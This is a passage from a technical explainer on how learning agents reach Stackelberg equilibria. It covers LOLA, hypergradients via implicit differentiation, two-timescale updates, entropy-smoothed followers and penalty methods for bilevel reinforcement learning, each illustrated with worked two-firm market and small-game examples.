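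Opponent modelling has done better in small games. In the 2026 tournament by Lee and colleagues, LOLA with a fitted model came second of nine methods in the prisoner's dilemma. It averaged 1.96 per round against the other entrants, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3. The winner, Lee and colleagues' own learned update rule, averaged 2.18. Against a naive learner, LOLA scored 2.90 and its partner 2.60.

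## What changes when the follower is assumed to respond fully?

A leader that looks one step ahead accounts for only the first step of the follower's reaction. In the two-firm market, a LOLA leader with a look-ahead rate of 0.25 expects the follower to withdraw a quarter of a unit for each unit the leader adds, but the follower eventually withdraws half. The leader can correct this underestimate by anticipating more steps. If it anticipates all of them, it predicts the follower's best response, and its problem becomes the bilevel problem that defines a Stackelberg equilibrium.

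### From one step to the full response

The follower in the market produces *y* and has the gradient 12 − *x* − 2*y*, so a step of size η takes it to

$$y'=(1-2\eta)\,y+\eta\,(12-x)$$

Suppose the leader adds one unit and keeps it there. After one step, the follower's output is η lower than it would otherwise have been. Each later step keeps a fraction 1 − 2η of that difference and adds another η. After *n* steps, the follower's output has changed by the following amount for each unit the leader added:

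$$-\eta\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(1-2\eta)^k=-\frac{1-(1-2\eta)^n}{2}$$

A leader gets this slope by unrolling, which means writing out *n* follower updates and differentiating through all of them. With η = 0.25, the leader comes to rest at these outputs:

| Steps anticipated | Response slope | Leader's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 4.80 | 17.28 | 12.96 |
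| 2 | −0.375 | 5.33 | 17.78 | 11.11 |
| 3 | −0.4375 | 5.65 | 17.94 | 10.09 |
| all | −0.5 | 6 | 18 | 9 |

The limit is the same for any η at which the follower's own learning converges. With η = 0.75, where one-step LOLA overshoots and loses its whole gain, the first three slopes are −0.75, −0.375 and −0.5625, and later ones approach −0.5. With η = 1, the slopes alternate between −1 and 0 because the follower's steps are too large for its learning to converge.

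Unrolling takes more computation when the follower learns slowly. If the follower learns in steps of 0.01, the leader has to unroll 35 steps to capture half of the follower's reaction and 194 to capture 98% of it.

### The leader's total derivative

Implicit differentiation gives the slope of −0.5 directly. The follower's gradient is zero at a best response, and it stays zero as the leader moves, as long as the follower keeps playing its best response. In the market, this means 12 − *x* − 2*y* = 0, so *y* falls by half a unit whenever *x* rises by one.

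The general derivation follows the same reasoning. Start from the follower's optimality condition:

$$\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2\big(\theta_1,\theta_2^*(\theta_1)\big)=0$$

The leader's parameters appear in it twice, directly and through the best response. Differentiating with respect to $\theta_1$ therefore gives two terms, which must cancel:

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2+\frac{d\theta_2^*}{d\theta_1}\,H=0\quad\text{where}\quad H=\nabla^2_{\theta_2}V_2$$

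The matrix *H* is the follower's Hessian. It holds the second derivatives of the follower's return with respect to the follower's own parameters, and so describes how sharply that return curves. Solving for the response and applying the chain rule gives the leader's total derivative, or hypergradient:

$$\frac{dV_1}{d\theta_1}=\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1-\big(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2\big)\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$$

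This is LOLA's gradient with $-H^{-1}$ in place of the look-ahead rate η. Fiez and colleagues describe the change as giving the follower a Newton step, which divides the gradient by the curvature, instead of a step of fixed size. In the market, *H* is −2, so $-H^{-1}$ is 0.5, the only rate at which LOLA reached the Stackelberg output. If a follower has many parameters, its return may curve a hundred times more sharply in one direction than in another, so no single η is right for both.

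The formula is valid where the follower's gradient is zero and *H* is invertible. The implicit function theorem then guarantees that, near that point, exactly one smooth function maps each choice of the leader to a stationary point of the follower. *H* must also be negative definite, so that the follower's return curves downward in every direction and the point is a local maximum rather than a minimum. The theorem applies only near this point, so the formula doesn't account for a much better response further away.

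In practice *H* may be singular or nearly so. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) therefore replace $-H^{-1}$ with $(-H+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where λ is positive. They note that as λ grows, the leader's update first resembles LOLA and then becomes the ordinary policy gradient. In the market the replacement equals 1/(2 + λ), so a leader with λ = 2 behaves exactly like LOLA with a look-ahead rate of 0.25. A large λ makes the inverse safe to compute, but it also removes most of the follower's response from the leader's update.

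Some methods leave out the response term. Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game in which one player learns a model of the environment and the other learns a policy that does well in that model. They let the follower take many steps towards its best response, then move the leader along its naive gradient. Their algorithms needed less data than earlier ones. In the market, however, the leader would lose the whole advantage of leading, even if the follower responded first, because the leader's derivative would leave out that response. With the follower at (12 − *x*)/2, the leader's naive gradient is 6 − 1.5*x*, which is zero at 4 units, the naive outcome.

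### A local version of the equilibrium

A learner that follows gradients can't tell whether it has found the best strategy overall or only the best one nearby. Fiez and colleagues therefore define a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, which needs to be optimal only locally. In the form that Loftin and colleagues give for agents that maximise payoffs, a pair of strategies qualifies if

- the follower's gradient is zero and its Hessian is negative definite
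- the leader's hypergradient is zero, and the second derivative of the leader's return, with the follower's response included, is negative definite.

Outputs of 6 and 3 in the market meet both conditions. The leader's naive gradient at that point is −3, so a naive learner placed there would move away from it.

The differential Stackelberg definition can exclude poor Nash equilibria. Suppose two agents control *x* and *y* and both receive −*x*² − *y*² + 3*xy*. At *x* = *y* = 0, neither agent gains by moving alone, but both gain if they move together. The follower's best response is *y* = 1.5*x*, which makes the leader's payoff 1.25*x*², so a leader that accounts for the response moves away from zero. Loftin and colleagues state that the local Nash and Stackelberg definitions are equivalent whenever the agents share a payoff function, but this example shows that they are not. Every differential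 Stackelberg equilibrium of such a game is a local Nash equilibrium, but some local Nash equilibria, including the one at zero here, are not Stackelberg equilibria.

### Why the leader has to learn slowly

The hypergradient formula assumes that the follower is already at its best response. The leader could wait for the follower to converge before every step, but that takes a long time. Fiez and colleagues instead let both agents update together and shrink the leader's step size faster than the follower's. In their market simulation, the step sizes at update *k* are 1/*k* for the leader and $1/k^{2/3}$ for the follower. The follower's step is ten times as large as the leader's after a thousand updates and a hundred times as large after a million, so the follower has almost caught up by the time the leader has moved noticeably.

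Their strongest guarantee is for zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. At a resting point of such a game, a small change in the follower's parameters affects the leader's hypergradient in two ways, which cancel to first order. The stability of the joint system then depends on two separate conditions, one on the leader's curvature and one on the follower's. These are the curvature conditions in the definition above, so every stable resting point is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. Naive learners have no such guarantee, and even in zero-sum games they can settle at points that are not Nash equilibria.

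Fiez and colleagues prove that the agents converge to such an equilibrium with probability one when they learn with noisy gradients and two step sizes. The proof assumes that the follower has a single resting point for each leader strategy, which it reaches from any starting point, and that the leader's own dynamics also have a single resting point of this kind. Few neural networks are likely to meet these conditions.

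In general-sum games the cancellation fails. Fiez and colleagues point out that the dynamics can then cycle or converge to a stable point that isn't a Stackelberg equilibrium. Their guarantees now cover only agents that start close enough to a stable differential Stackelberg equilibrium. These agents converge to it, and after a finite time they stay near it with high probability.

*A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm* (2026) reports the same failures in gradient-based methods and proposes a remedy from control theory. Its algorithm treats the two zero-gradient conditions as surfaces, drives the strategies onto them in finite time, and uses the curvature conditions to push the strategies away from false solutions. It found a valid local equilibrium in all 500 nonconvex test problems, in a median of 26 iterations, while the fastest competing methods that also solved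 every problem took 456. False solutions can therefore be avoided, at least by a solver that can check both agents' curvature.

Fiez and colleagues also simulated a game in which two players choose positions on a circle. Both want to be near the same spot and far from each other. Leading lowered the leader's loss from −0.77 to −0.81 and raised the follower's from −1.3 to −1.05, so the follower's loss rose about six times as much as the leader's fell. The game had two equilibria, and the players' starting positions determined which one they reached.

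Their other experiments trained generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator tries to distinguish it from real data. The generator was the leader. When the task was to learn the covariance of a distribution, the Stackelberg update converged in fewer iterations than simultaneous learning, which cycled. When the data formed eight clusters in a circle, simultaneous learning again cycled and performed poorly until the step sizes decayed, while the Stackelberg update quickly came close to the true distribution. In an easier task with four clusters, both methods worked.

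Fiez and colleagues also generated realistic handwritten digits with larger networks, mainly to show that the second derivatives are manageable at that scale. For the digits, they regularised the follower's response with a parameter of 5,000, compared with 1 for the four-cluster task. A value that large would almost remove the response term unless the discriminator's curvature was of a similar size, so the digits are weak evidence for the full Stackelberg gradient.

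### Measuring the response instead of deriving it

A leader that doesn't know the follower's second derivatives can instead measure its own payoff after the follower has reacted. In the method of Loftin and colleagues, the leader randomly shifts each parameter up or down by a small amount δ and plays the shifted strategy for several stages while the follower learns. It then divides its final payoff by each parameter's signed shift and moves that parameter in proportion to the result.

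The market example shows why this works. Suppose the leader produces 4 units and δ is 0.5. If the leader shifts up to 4.5, the follower settles at 3.75 and the leader earns 16.875. If it shifts down to 3.5, the follower settles at 4.25 and the leader earns 14.875. Dividing these earnings by the signed shifts gives 33.75 and −29.75, whose average is 2, the leader's full derivative at that point. If the leader doesn't wait for the follower to adjust, the follower is still producing 4 units and the leader earns 15.75 with either shift. The average is then zero, so the leader stays at the naive outcome.

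Single estimates of 33.75 and −29.75 are very noisy when the true value is 2. Loftin and colleagues suggest subtracting a baseline, the leader's payoff against the follower's previous strategy. Here the baseline is 16, and subtracting it changes the estimates to 1.75 and 2.25.

The leader has to shrink δ over time to converge to the optimum, but as δ shrinks, the same error in the follower's response distorts the estimate more. The follower's distance from its best response must therefore shrink faster than δ. If the follower climbs its gradient and its payoff is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downward by at least some minimum amount everywhere, that distance falls by at least a constant factor at every stage. The periods of commitment then need to grow only logarithmically with the number of leader updates. Without a minimum curvature, the follower may move so slowly that the leader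 treats an unfinished response as final.

Loftin and colleagues prove that the leader's strategy converges to points where the leader's total derivative is zero, if the follower's best response is unique and varies smoothly. They demonstrate this in a market where the price is 50 minus total output and each unit costs 1. Over 32 runs, the leader's average output approached the Stackelberg level of 24.5 and the follower's approached 12.25, with average profits of about 300 and 150.

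*Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Ratto, Williams and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate trials with continuous oscillation. Each agent keeps varying its strategy slightly and infers the slope of its cost from the measured changes. The same equations can converge close to a Nash equilibrium or close to a Stackelberg equilibrium, depending only on how the speeds are set. The leader's measurements include the follower's response if the follower settles within one of the leader's oscillations. If the follower reacts too slowly for that, the leader effectively measures its cost with the follower held fixed. The Stackelberg proof covers two agents with one parameter each and requires a unique best response and a minimum curvature.

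### Where the smooth theory breaks

Even simple games can violate these conditions. In the toy game with payoffs *xy* and −*xy*, the follower's payoff is linear in *y*, so its Hessian is zero and has no inverse. LOLA still works there because it doesn't invert the Hessian. If *y* must lie between −1 and 1, the follower's best response jumps from 1 to −1 as *x* rises past zero. The leader then earns −|*x*|, which is continuous but has a corner at the optimum.

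The leader's payoff can also jump. *Neural Operators Can Play Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (2024) gives an example in which the leader chooses $u_0$ and the follower chooses $u_1$, both between 0 and 1. The follower's loss is $u_0u_1$ and the leader's is $-u_1$. The follower chooses zero for any positive $u_0$. It is indifferent only at $u_0=0$, and if it then picks 1, the leader's loss drops from 0 to −1. The leader's loss is flat everywhere else, so no gradient points towards the optimum.

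In the game from Garrido-Merchán in which the leader commits to playing top with probability *p*, following the gradient can take the leader past its best commitment. The leader earns 3 + *p* when *p* is below one half, because the follower goes right, and 1 + *p* when it is above, because the follower goes left. The best commitment is at the jump, *p* = 0.5, and is worth 3.5. On either side of the jump, the follower's choice doesn't change with *p*, so the response adds nothing to the derivative and the leader's gradient is 1. A leader that starts at *p* = 0.3 and moves in steps of 0.03 reaches 0.48, where it earns 3.48. Its next step takes it to 0.51, where it earns 1.51. The gradient is still 1, so the leader continues to *p* = 1 and earns 2, the same as it would get without leading.

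LOLA avoids stopping near one half, but only by accident. With the two players' probabilities as parameters, its gradient for *p* is 1 − 4η everywhere, so the leader moves to *p* = 0 and earns 3 if η is above 0.25, or to *p* = 1 and earns 2 if η is below 0.25. A leader that measures its payoff at shifted strategies would detect the jump. At *p* = 0.48 with shifts of 0.05, it compares payoffs of 1.53 and 3.43 and gets a slope of −19, which pushes *p* sharply down. However, Loftin and colleagues' convergence proof assumes a smooth response, so it doesn't cover this case.

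The problem becomes smoother if the follower randomises a little. Suppose the follower also receives a bonus of 0.05 times the entropy of its choice, a measure of how random the choice is. Its probability of going left then rises steeply but continuously as *p* passes one half, so the hypergradient exists everywhere and is informative near the edge. The leader's best commitment becomes *p* = 0.39, a safe distance from the edge, and earns 3.37. But a leader that starts above *p* = 0.61 and follows its hypergradient still ends up at *p* = 1, a worse local optimum that earns 2.

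When the followers choose among a finite number of actions, a leader can handle the jumps directly. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) divides the leader's strategies into regions within which every follower's best action stays the same. Here there are two regions, one below one half and one above. The leader can optimise within each region and compare the results. The paper shows that the number of regions doesn't grow exponentially with the number of followers.

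With several followers, the response can also be ambiguous, because it is a Nash equilibrium of the game they play among themselves, and that game may have more than one. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) rules this out by assuming strong monotonicity, a counterpart of strong concavity for games, which makes the followers' equilibrium unique. Without such an assumption, the leader has to know which equilibrium the followers will reach. It could plan for the equilibrium that is best or worst for itself, but *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* (2021) shows that either plan can give it an arbitrarily bad payoff if the followers reach their equilibria at random. The paper's method instead samples equilibria from the distribution the followers produce and uses the samples to compute gradients.

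Cianchi, Sanjab and Grammatico (2026), in *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization*, work through a small game in which one leader faces two followers with infinitely many equilibria. If the followers keep switching between them, the leader's strategy never settles. If the followers choose an equilibrium by a fixed rule that depends on the leader's strategy, but the leader ignores this dependence, its strategy settles at a point that isn't even locally optimal. The leader finds the optimum only when it includes the rule in its derivative. Since a leader rarely knows such a rule, Cianchi and colleagues let it impose one. The leader adds a small incentive to the followers' objectives that makes their equilibrium unique, then gradually reduces the incentive to zero. It needs to observe only the followers' responses, not their payoffs. This works for a leader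 that can alter the followers' objectives, such as the manager of an energy-trading community in their simulations, but a rival firm usually can't.

### Can a follower observe a set of weights?

All of this assumes that the follower knows what the leader has committed to. A firm's output is a single public number, but a learning agent's policy may consist of millions of network weights. The follower can learn a response from experience, without reading the weights, if the leader keeps its policy fixed for long enough, as in the method of Loftin and colleagues.

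A follower that learns from experience is slow to recognise a randomised policy. In Garrido-Merchán's game, a follower facing a leader with *p* = 0.49 needs about 10,000 rounds to establish, by a margin of two standard errors, that *p* is below one half. If the leader gives up 0.09 of its payoff by playing *p* = 0.4 instead, the follower needs only about 100 rounds.

A follower learning from experience also sees only how the leader acts in situations that arise. If it always defects against tit-for-tat, it sees the leader cooperate once and then defect forever. It would have to try cooperating to find out that the leader would cooperate in return. Publishing the leader's weights would help, since the follower could then simulate the leader in any situation, although it would still have to compute its best response.

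The follower cannot tell from experience or publication whether the leader will keep the same weights. The leader in the market gains by breaking its commitment once the follower has cut back, and a network can break its commitment with only a little more training. Garrido-Merchán argues that a leader that can be retrained is not committed, so its credibility depends on how its developers train and update it, not on the game. In an experiment, the researcher makes the commitment credible by controlling when the leader updates. Outside the laboratory, people use contracts and reputation to make commitments credible, and Garrido-Merchán lists adapting them to learning agents as an open problem.

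## How is the leader's gradient computed when the followers are reinforcement learners?

In the two-firm market, the follower chooses a single number, but in a Markov game it chooses a policy that covers every state it might reach. Its best choice in one state depends on what the leader will do in later states, and both agents have to learn from sampled episodes. Researchers call the leader's problem in this setting bilevel reinforcement learning. One example is designing the layout of a warehouse where robots learn to work.

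The hypergradient still exists in principle, but its formula contains the inverse of the follower's Hessian. For a large neural network, the Hessian is too big to invert, and the leader would first have to estimate it from noisy episodes. ST-MADDPG is a method that follows the total derivative. *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method's products with the inverse Hessian take a lot of computation and often make the updates unstable.

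The Hessian's inverse may also not exist. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024) point out in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* that the follower's return is not concave in its policy, so the standard conditions for implicit differentiation fail. In a one-state game, for example, the return is linear in the follower's action probabilities, so the Hessian is zero and the best response jumps between actions, as in Garrido-Merchán's game.

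### A follower with an entropy bonus

Kudo and colleagues remove the jump with an entropy bonus, like the one that smoothed Garrido-Merchán's game. At every step, the follower also receives β times the entropy of its action choice. Let $Q_2(b)$ be the follower's return if it takes action *b* now and plays optimally afterwards, including later bonuses. The follower then has exactly one best response, which gives every action some probability:

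$$\pi_2(b)=\frac{\exp\big(Q_2(b)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{b'}\exp\big(Q_2(b')/\beta\big)}$$

With two actions, only the gap Δ between their values matters. The follower picks the first action with probability $q=1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\beta})$, and this probability responds to the gap at the rate

$$\frac{dq}{d\Delta}=\frac{q(1-q)}{\beta}$$

For β = 0.1, the rate is 2.5 when the actions are tied and about 0.0005 when the gap is 1. The bonus gives the follower's objective the curvature it lacked. Its second derivative with respect to *q* is now −β/(*q*(1 − *q*)), and the rate above equals $-H^{-1}$ in the general formula.

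The hypergradient for a single decision follows from the product rule. Let $Q_1(b)$ be the leader's return when the follower takes action *b*, so that the leader expects $\sum_b\pi_2(b)\,Q_1(b)$. The leader's parameters $\theta_1$ affect both factors, which gives a direct term and an indirect term:

$$\sum_b \pi_2(b)\,\nabla_{\theta_1}Q_1(b)+\sum_b Q_1(b)\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\pi_2(b)$$

Differentiating the follower's policy gives

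$$\nabla_{\theta_1}\pi_2(b)=\frac{\pi_2(b)}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_{\theta_1}Q_2(b)-\sum_{b'}\pi_2(b')\,\nabla_{\theta_1}Q_2(b')\Big)$$

An action becomes more likely if the leader's change raises its value to the follower by more than the average. Substituting this into the indirect term gives 1/β times the covariance between $Q_1$ and $\nabla_{\theta_1}Q_2$. A covariance stays the same whichever of its two factors has its mean subtracted, so the indirect term can also be written as

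$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_b\pi_2(b)\,B_1(b)\,\nabla_{\theta_1}Q_2(b)\quad\text{where}\quad B_1(b)=Q_1(b)-\sum_{b'}\pi_2(b')\,Q_1(b')$$

Kudo and colleagues call $B_1$ the benefit. It is positive for follower actions that are better than average for the leader, and the indirect term moves the leader towards making those actions more attractive to the follower.

### What the choice of β does

Garrido-Merchán's game shows the effect of β. The leader commits to playing top with probability *p*. Going left is then worth *p* to the follower and going right is worth 1 − *p*, a gap of 2*p* − 1. If the follower goes left with probability *q*, the leader earns 3 + *p* − 2*q*. The direct term of the leader's gradient is always 1, and the indirect term is −4*q*(1 − *q*)/β.

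| β | Indirect term at the tie (*p* = 0.5) | Leader's best *p* | Return against this follower | Return of the same *p* against an exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −20 | 0.39 | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| 0.1 | −10 | 0.32 | 3.27 | 3.32 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 0.06 | 2.77 | 3.06 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 2.54 | 2 |

A small β keeps the problem close to the original one but makes its gradients hard to use. At β = 0.05 and *p* = 0.3, the indirect term is only −0.03, so the leader's gradient barely reflects that the follower is about to switch. At *p* = 0.5, the whole gradient is −19, and a step size of 0.03 would push *p* below zero.

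A large β makes the gradients gentle but changes the problem being optimised. At β = 1, the follower goes left only 73% of the time against a leader that always plays top, and always playing top is the leader's best policy. Against a follower that best-responds, the leader gains nothing from leading with that policy.

The right β therefore depends on why the bonus is included. If the real followers randomise in this way, the leader should use the β that matches their behaviour. If the researcher adds the bonus only to obtain a derivative, β introduces error, and a leader trained with a large β may do badly with followers that randomise less.

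### From one decision to a whole policy

In a Markov game, the leader also influences the follower through what it will do later. Kudo and colleagues derive the hypergradient for a game in which the follower sees the leader's action *a* before choosing *b*. If both agents use the discount factor γ, it is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{Q_1(s,a,b)\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_1(a\mid s)}_{\text{direct term}}+\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,B_1(s,a,b)\,\nabla_{\theta_1}Q_2(s,a,b)}_{\text{indirect term}}\Big]$$

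The average runs over the states and actions that the two policies produce, with later steps discounted. The direct term is the ordinary policy gradient against a fixed follower. The indirect term has the same form as before, but $\nabla_{\theta_1}Q_2$ now adds up the leader's influence over the rest of the episode:

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}Q_2(s,a,b)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^t\,V_2(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

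Here $V_2(s_t,a_t)$ is the follower's expected return once the leader has played $a_t$ in state $s_t$. If the follower does well after a later leader action, making that action more likely raises the value of every earlier follower choice that leads to it. Kudo and colleagues start the sum at *t* = 0, but the extra term is the same for all follower actions, so its contribution averages to zero. When the leader sets features of the environment instead of playing, the indirect term has the same form, and the direct term contains the derivatives of the leader's rewards and of the transition probabilities.

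To estimate this gradient, the leader waits until the follower has learned its best response, then records a batch of episodes. It uses them to update a critic, a learned estimate of $Q_1$. For each recorded step, it computes the benefit from the critic and the follower's action probabilities, and adds up the terms of $\nabla_{\theta_1}Q_2$ over the rest of the episode. The calculation needs no second derivatives because the exponential form of the policy directly gives the follower's response to a change in its values.

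The leader needs the follower's actions, policy and value function, as well as β, but it doesn't need to know which algorithm the follower used to learn. Kudo and colleagues call such a follower a white-box follower. The follower only has to learn a near-optimal policy each time the leader changes, and it needs no information about the leader's rewards or parameters.

An earlier method, HPGD by Thoma and colleagues, estimates the same hypergradient but subtracts the mean from $\nabla_{\theta_1}Q_2$ instead of $Q_1$. That requires several episodes that pass through the same state with different follower actions, or a simulator that can start from any state. Such episodes become rare as β shrinks. With β = 0.1 and a gap of 1 between the values of two actions, the follower takes the worse one about once in 22,000 visits. Subtracting the mean from $Q_1$ avoids the need for repeated visits, although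 the leader's critic still has to estimate the value of actions that the follower hardly ever takes.

Kudo and colleagues compared the methods in a maze with 104 states. The leader earned a reward when the follower passed through a target cell, and it could steer the follower there by placing penalties in cells, which reduced its own reward. With a batch size of 100 and β between 0.001 and 0.005, their method did best throughout. At β = 0.001, HPGD without its simulator and a naive leader that used only the direct term both placed no penalties and earned nothing. HPGD estimated the indirect term so poorly that its leader responded mostly to the reward it lost by placing penalties.

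A smaller game shows what the indirect term contributes. From a starting state, the follower can go to state A or state B, and it earns 1 either way. The leader earns 1 only when the follower goes to A. With probability *p*, the leader then lets the follower collect 2 and move on to B. Otherwise, the leader sends it straight back to the start, and the follower loses 1. Sending it back brings the next visit sooner, so the leader wants *p* low, but not so low that the follower stops going to A.

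Ignoring discounting and the entropy bonus, the follower is indifferent between A and B at *p* = 0.4, because a trip through A earns it 1.2 in an average of 2.4 steps and a trip through B earns 1 in 2 steps, both 0.5 per step. Leaders that used only the direct term kept *p* at about 0.4, and the follower went to A 47% of the time. The hypergradient leader settled at a *p* of about 0.53, and the follower almost always went to A. Again ignoring discounting, the hypergradient leader earns about 0.40 per step, compared with 0.21 for the leaders that used only the direct term.

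The direct term alone works better when the agents' interests are closer. In a simulated building, the leader set insulation and airflow, and the follower controlled the heating and cooling. A leader using only the direct term still improved, but more slowly than one using the full hypergradient. In all these experiments, Kudo and colleagues computed the follower's best response with a dedicated solver, so the results provide little evidence about followers whose learning is slow or incomplete.

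### When the follower's rewards are hidden

A leader rarely has access to another agent's value function. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, assume that the leader sees only the follower's behaviour. The leader uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward function that would make this behaviour optimal. It then trains a surrogate follower on the estimated rewards and computes the hypergradient from the surrogate. The leader doesn't need to know β because it estimates the rewards divided by β.

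Many reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour. Suppose that a follower gets a reward of 1 for entering a room and −1 for leaving it. Ignoring discounting, the two rewards cancel over a visit, so the follower behaves as if neither existed. But its value while inside the room is 1 lower, because the −1 is still to come. This ambiguity is harmless when training a single agent, because the optimal policy is the same. But the hypergradient contains the follower's value directly, so the ambiguity can bias it by any amount.

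The leader's learning helps resolve this. Whether such payments cancel depends on how the follower's actions lead from one state to the next. The leader's updates change this, so a false reward function that fits the follower's behaviour before an update may not fit it afterwards. Kusaka and colleagues prove that combining the estimates from enough different leader policies recovers the true rewards up to a constant, which doesn't affect the hypergradient. The proof assumes that the rewards are a weighted sum of known features, that the follower plays its exact best response, and that the leader's policies vary enough to distinguish between the remaining candidate reward functions.

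With limited data, some combinations of features hardly vary. The method discards them, because dividing by their tiny variances would produce enormous reward estimates. In a building with eight temperature zones, a version that estimated the rewards only once, at the beginning, produced gradients with a norm of about 10 million. The full method kept the norm at around 10 and achieved a clearly higher return.

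Kusaka and colleagues' leader also earned more than a leader given the true rewards and transition probabilities. The latter's gradients had norms of about 1,000, and it got stuck at a poor solution. Kusaka and colleagues attribute the difference to the smoother rewards that their method estimates, and they stress that its gradient was not more accurate. In two other games, the two leaders performed about equally. Each comparison rests on three to five training runs. The method also still needs a simulator or a model of the environment to train the surrogate.

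### Replacing second derivatives with a penalty

Shen and colleagues avoid differentiating the best response altogether. Their leader optimises its own policy together with a draft of the follower's policy, and it pays a penalty if the draft falls short of the best response. When the agents maximise their returns, the objective is

$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)-\lambda\Big(\max_{\theta_2'}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2')-V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\Big)$$

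The bracket is the return that the follower would give up by playing the draft. At a best response, small changes in the follower's policy have no first-order effect on its return, so the leader can compute the gradient of the maximum by differentiating $V_2$ with the best response held fixed. The leader therefore needs only first derivatives, but it has to find an approximate best response before every update.

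In the two-firm market, the derivative of the follower's profit with respect to the leader's output is −*y*, so the penalty adds λ(*y*\* − *y*) to the leader's gradient, where *y*\* is the best response and *y* is the draft. The leader would like the follower to produce less, so the optimal draft is below the best response by *x*/(2λ). Multiplying this difference by λ gives *x*/2, which is exactly the response term in the hypergradient, so the penalty method computes a second-order effect by comparing first derivatives at two nearby points.

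The leader's final output is slightly too high, because the leader plans for a follower that accommodates it a little more than the real one would. The leader produces 6.67 units with λ = 5, 6.32 with λ = 10 and 6.03 with λ = 100, which is close to the Stackelberg output of 6. A larger λ also makes the objective steeper, so the leader must take smaller steps. Shen and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed to reduce the squared gradient below ε grows in proportion to λ/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. The guarantee concerns stationary points of the penalised problem and assumes that the returns are smooth and the follower's policy is regularised.

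They tested the method on ten random Markov games with 100 states and five actions for each agent. The leader earned more reward than it did with independent naive learning, and the follower's policy converged to a best response. They didn't compare the method with another Stackelberg method on these games. They also trained Atari players from preference labels, with a learned reward function as the leader and the player as the follower. The method did better than an earlier preference-learning method in BeamRider and MsPacman, and about as well in Seaquest.

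*Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* extends the penalty idea to several followers with continuous strategies. Each follower has its own penalty, which measures how much it could gain by changing its strategy while the others stayed at their equilibrium. The leader raises the penalty weights over time so that the approximation error disappears. With *k* followers, the method needs at most on the order of $k^2\varepsilon^{-6-\alpha}$ gradient evaluations to reach a gradient norm of ε, where α is an arbitrarily small positive number. Most of the computation goes into finding the followers' equilibrium with increasing accuracy. The proof relies on strong monotonicity, which Markov games generally lack.

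### Solving the game one state at a time

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Bi-level Actor-Critic for Multi-agent Coordination*, build the leader's advantage of moving first into the value estimates instead of the leader's gradient. Their method, Bi-AC, learns the value of each pair of actions for both agents and treats these values as the payoffs of a small game in each state. The leader picks the action that gives it the highest payoff after the follower replies, and the method uses the resulting payoffs to update the values of earlier states. A trained network outputs the follower's reply, so the method doesn't have to search through all the follower's actions. Training is centralised, with access to both agents' rewards.

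In one test, the agents earn 20 and 15 at the Stackelberg equilibrium, which is not a Nash equilibrium because the leader could get 30 by deviating. Bi-AC reached the Stackelberg equilibrium in all 100 runs. Five other algorithms never reached it, and both agents earned less with them. In a highway-merging simulation, the leading car went first 72% of the time with Bi-AC, compared with 58% for the best alternative. The cars crashed, so that neither went first, in 2.6% of runs with Bi-AC and 0.5% with independent learners.

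The convergence proof assumes that in every state, throughout training, some pair of actions is best for both agents, which excludes most conflicts of interest. Zhang and colleagues warn that even when the values converge, the result may not solve the leader's problem. In the game with states A and B, for example, the leader is better off sending the follower back once it has arrived at A, so a method that optimises each state separately will do so. The leader can attract the follower to A only by committing to a different choice in advance. When Kudo and colleagues adapted Bi-AC to this game, it did about as badly as the naive leader.

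State-by-state optimisation is correct when the followers are myopic, meaning that they care only about their immediate reward, because the leader's future actions then don't affect their present choices. *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses this to prove a stronger kind of guarantee. In the paper, the leader knows everyone's reward functions but has to learn how the state changes. It estimates the value of its actions by least squares, adds a bonus for situations it has rarely seen, and solves a Stackelberg game in each state using the followers' known rewards.

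The leader's total shortfall from its optimal policy over *K* episodes is at most on the order of $H^2\sqrt{d^3K}$, up to logarithmic factors, where *H* is the length of an episode and *d* is the number of features that describe the transitions. The bound on the average shortfall per episode therefore halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The bound compares the leader with the best policy overall, whereas the gradient methods are guaranteed to reach only a stationary point. Zhong and colleagues suggest new entrants in a market as an example of myopic followers, since the entrants can't be sure that the established firm will still exist later. The theory doesn't cover a follower that plans ahead, like the one deciding whether to visit A.

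### Using only the followers' responses

A leader that knows nothing about the followers' objectives can still estimate its gradient by trying out strategies. In *Follower Agnostic Learning in Stackelberg Games* (Maheshwari, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), the leader announces its current strategy and a slightly shifted one, and the followers adapt to each for *K* steps. The difference between the leader's two results, divided by the size of the shift, estimates the slope in that direction. This resembles the method of Loftin and colleagues with a baseline, except that there can be many followers and the leader shifts in a random direction.

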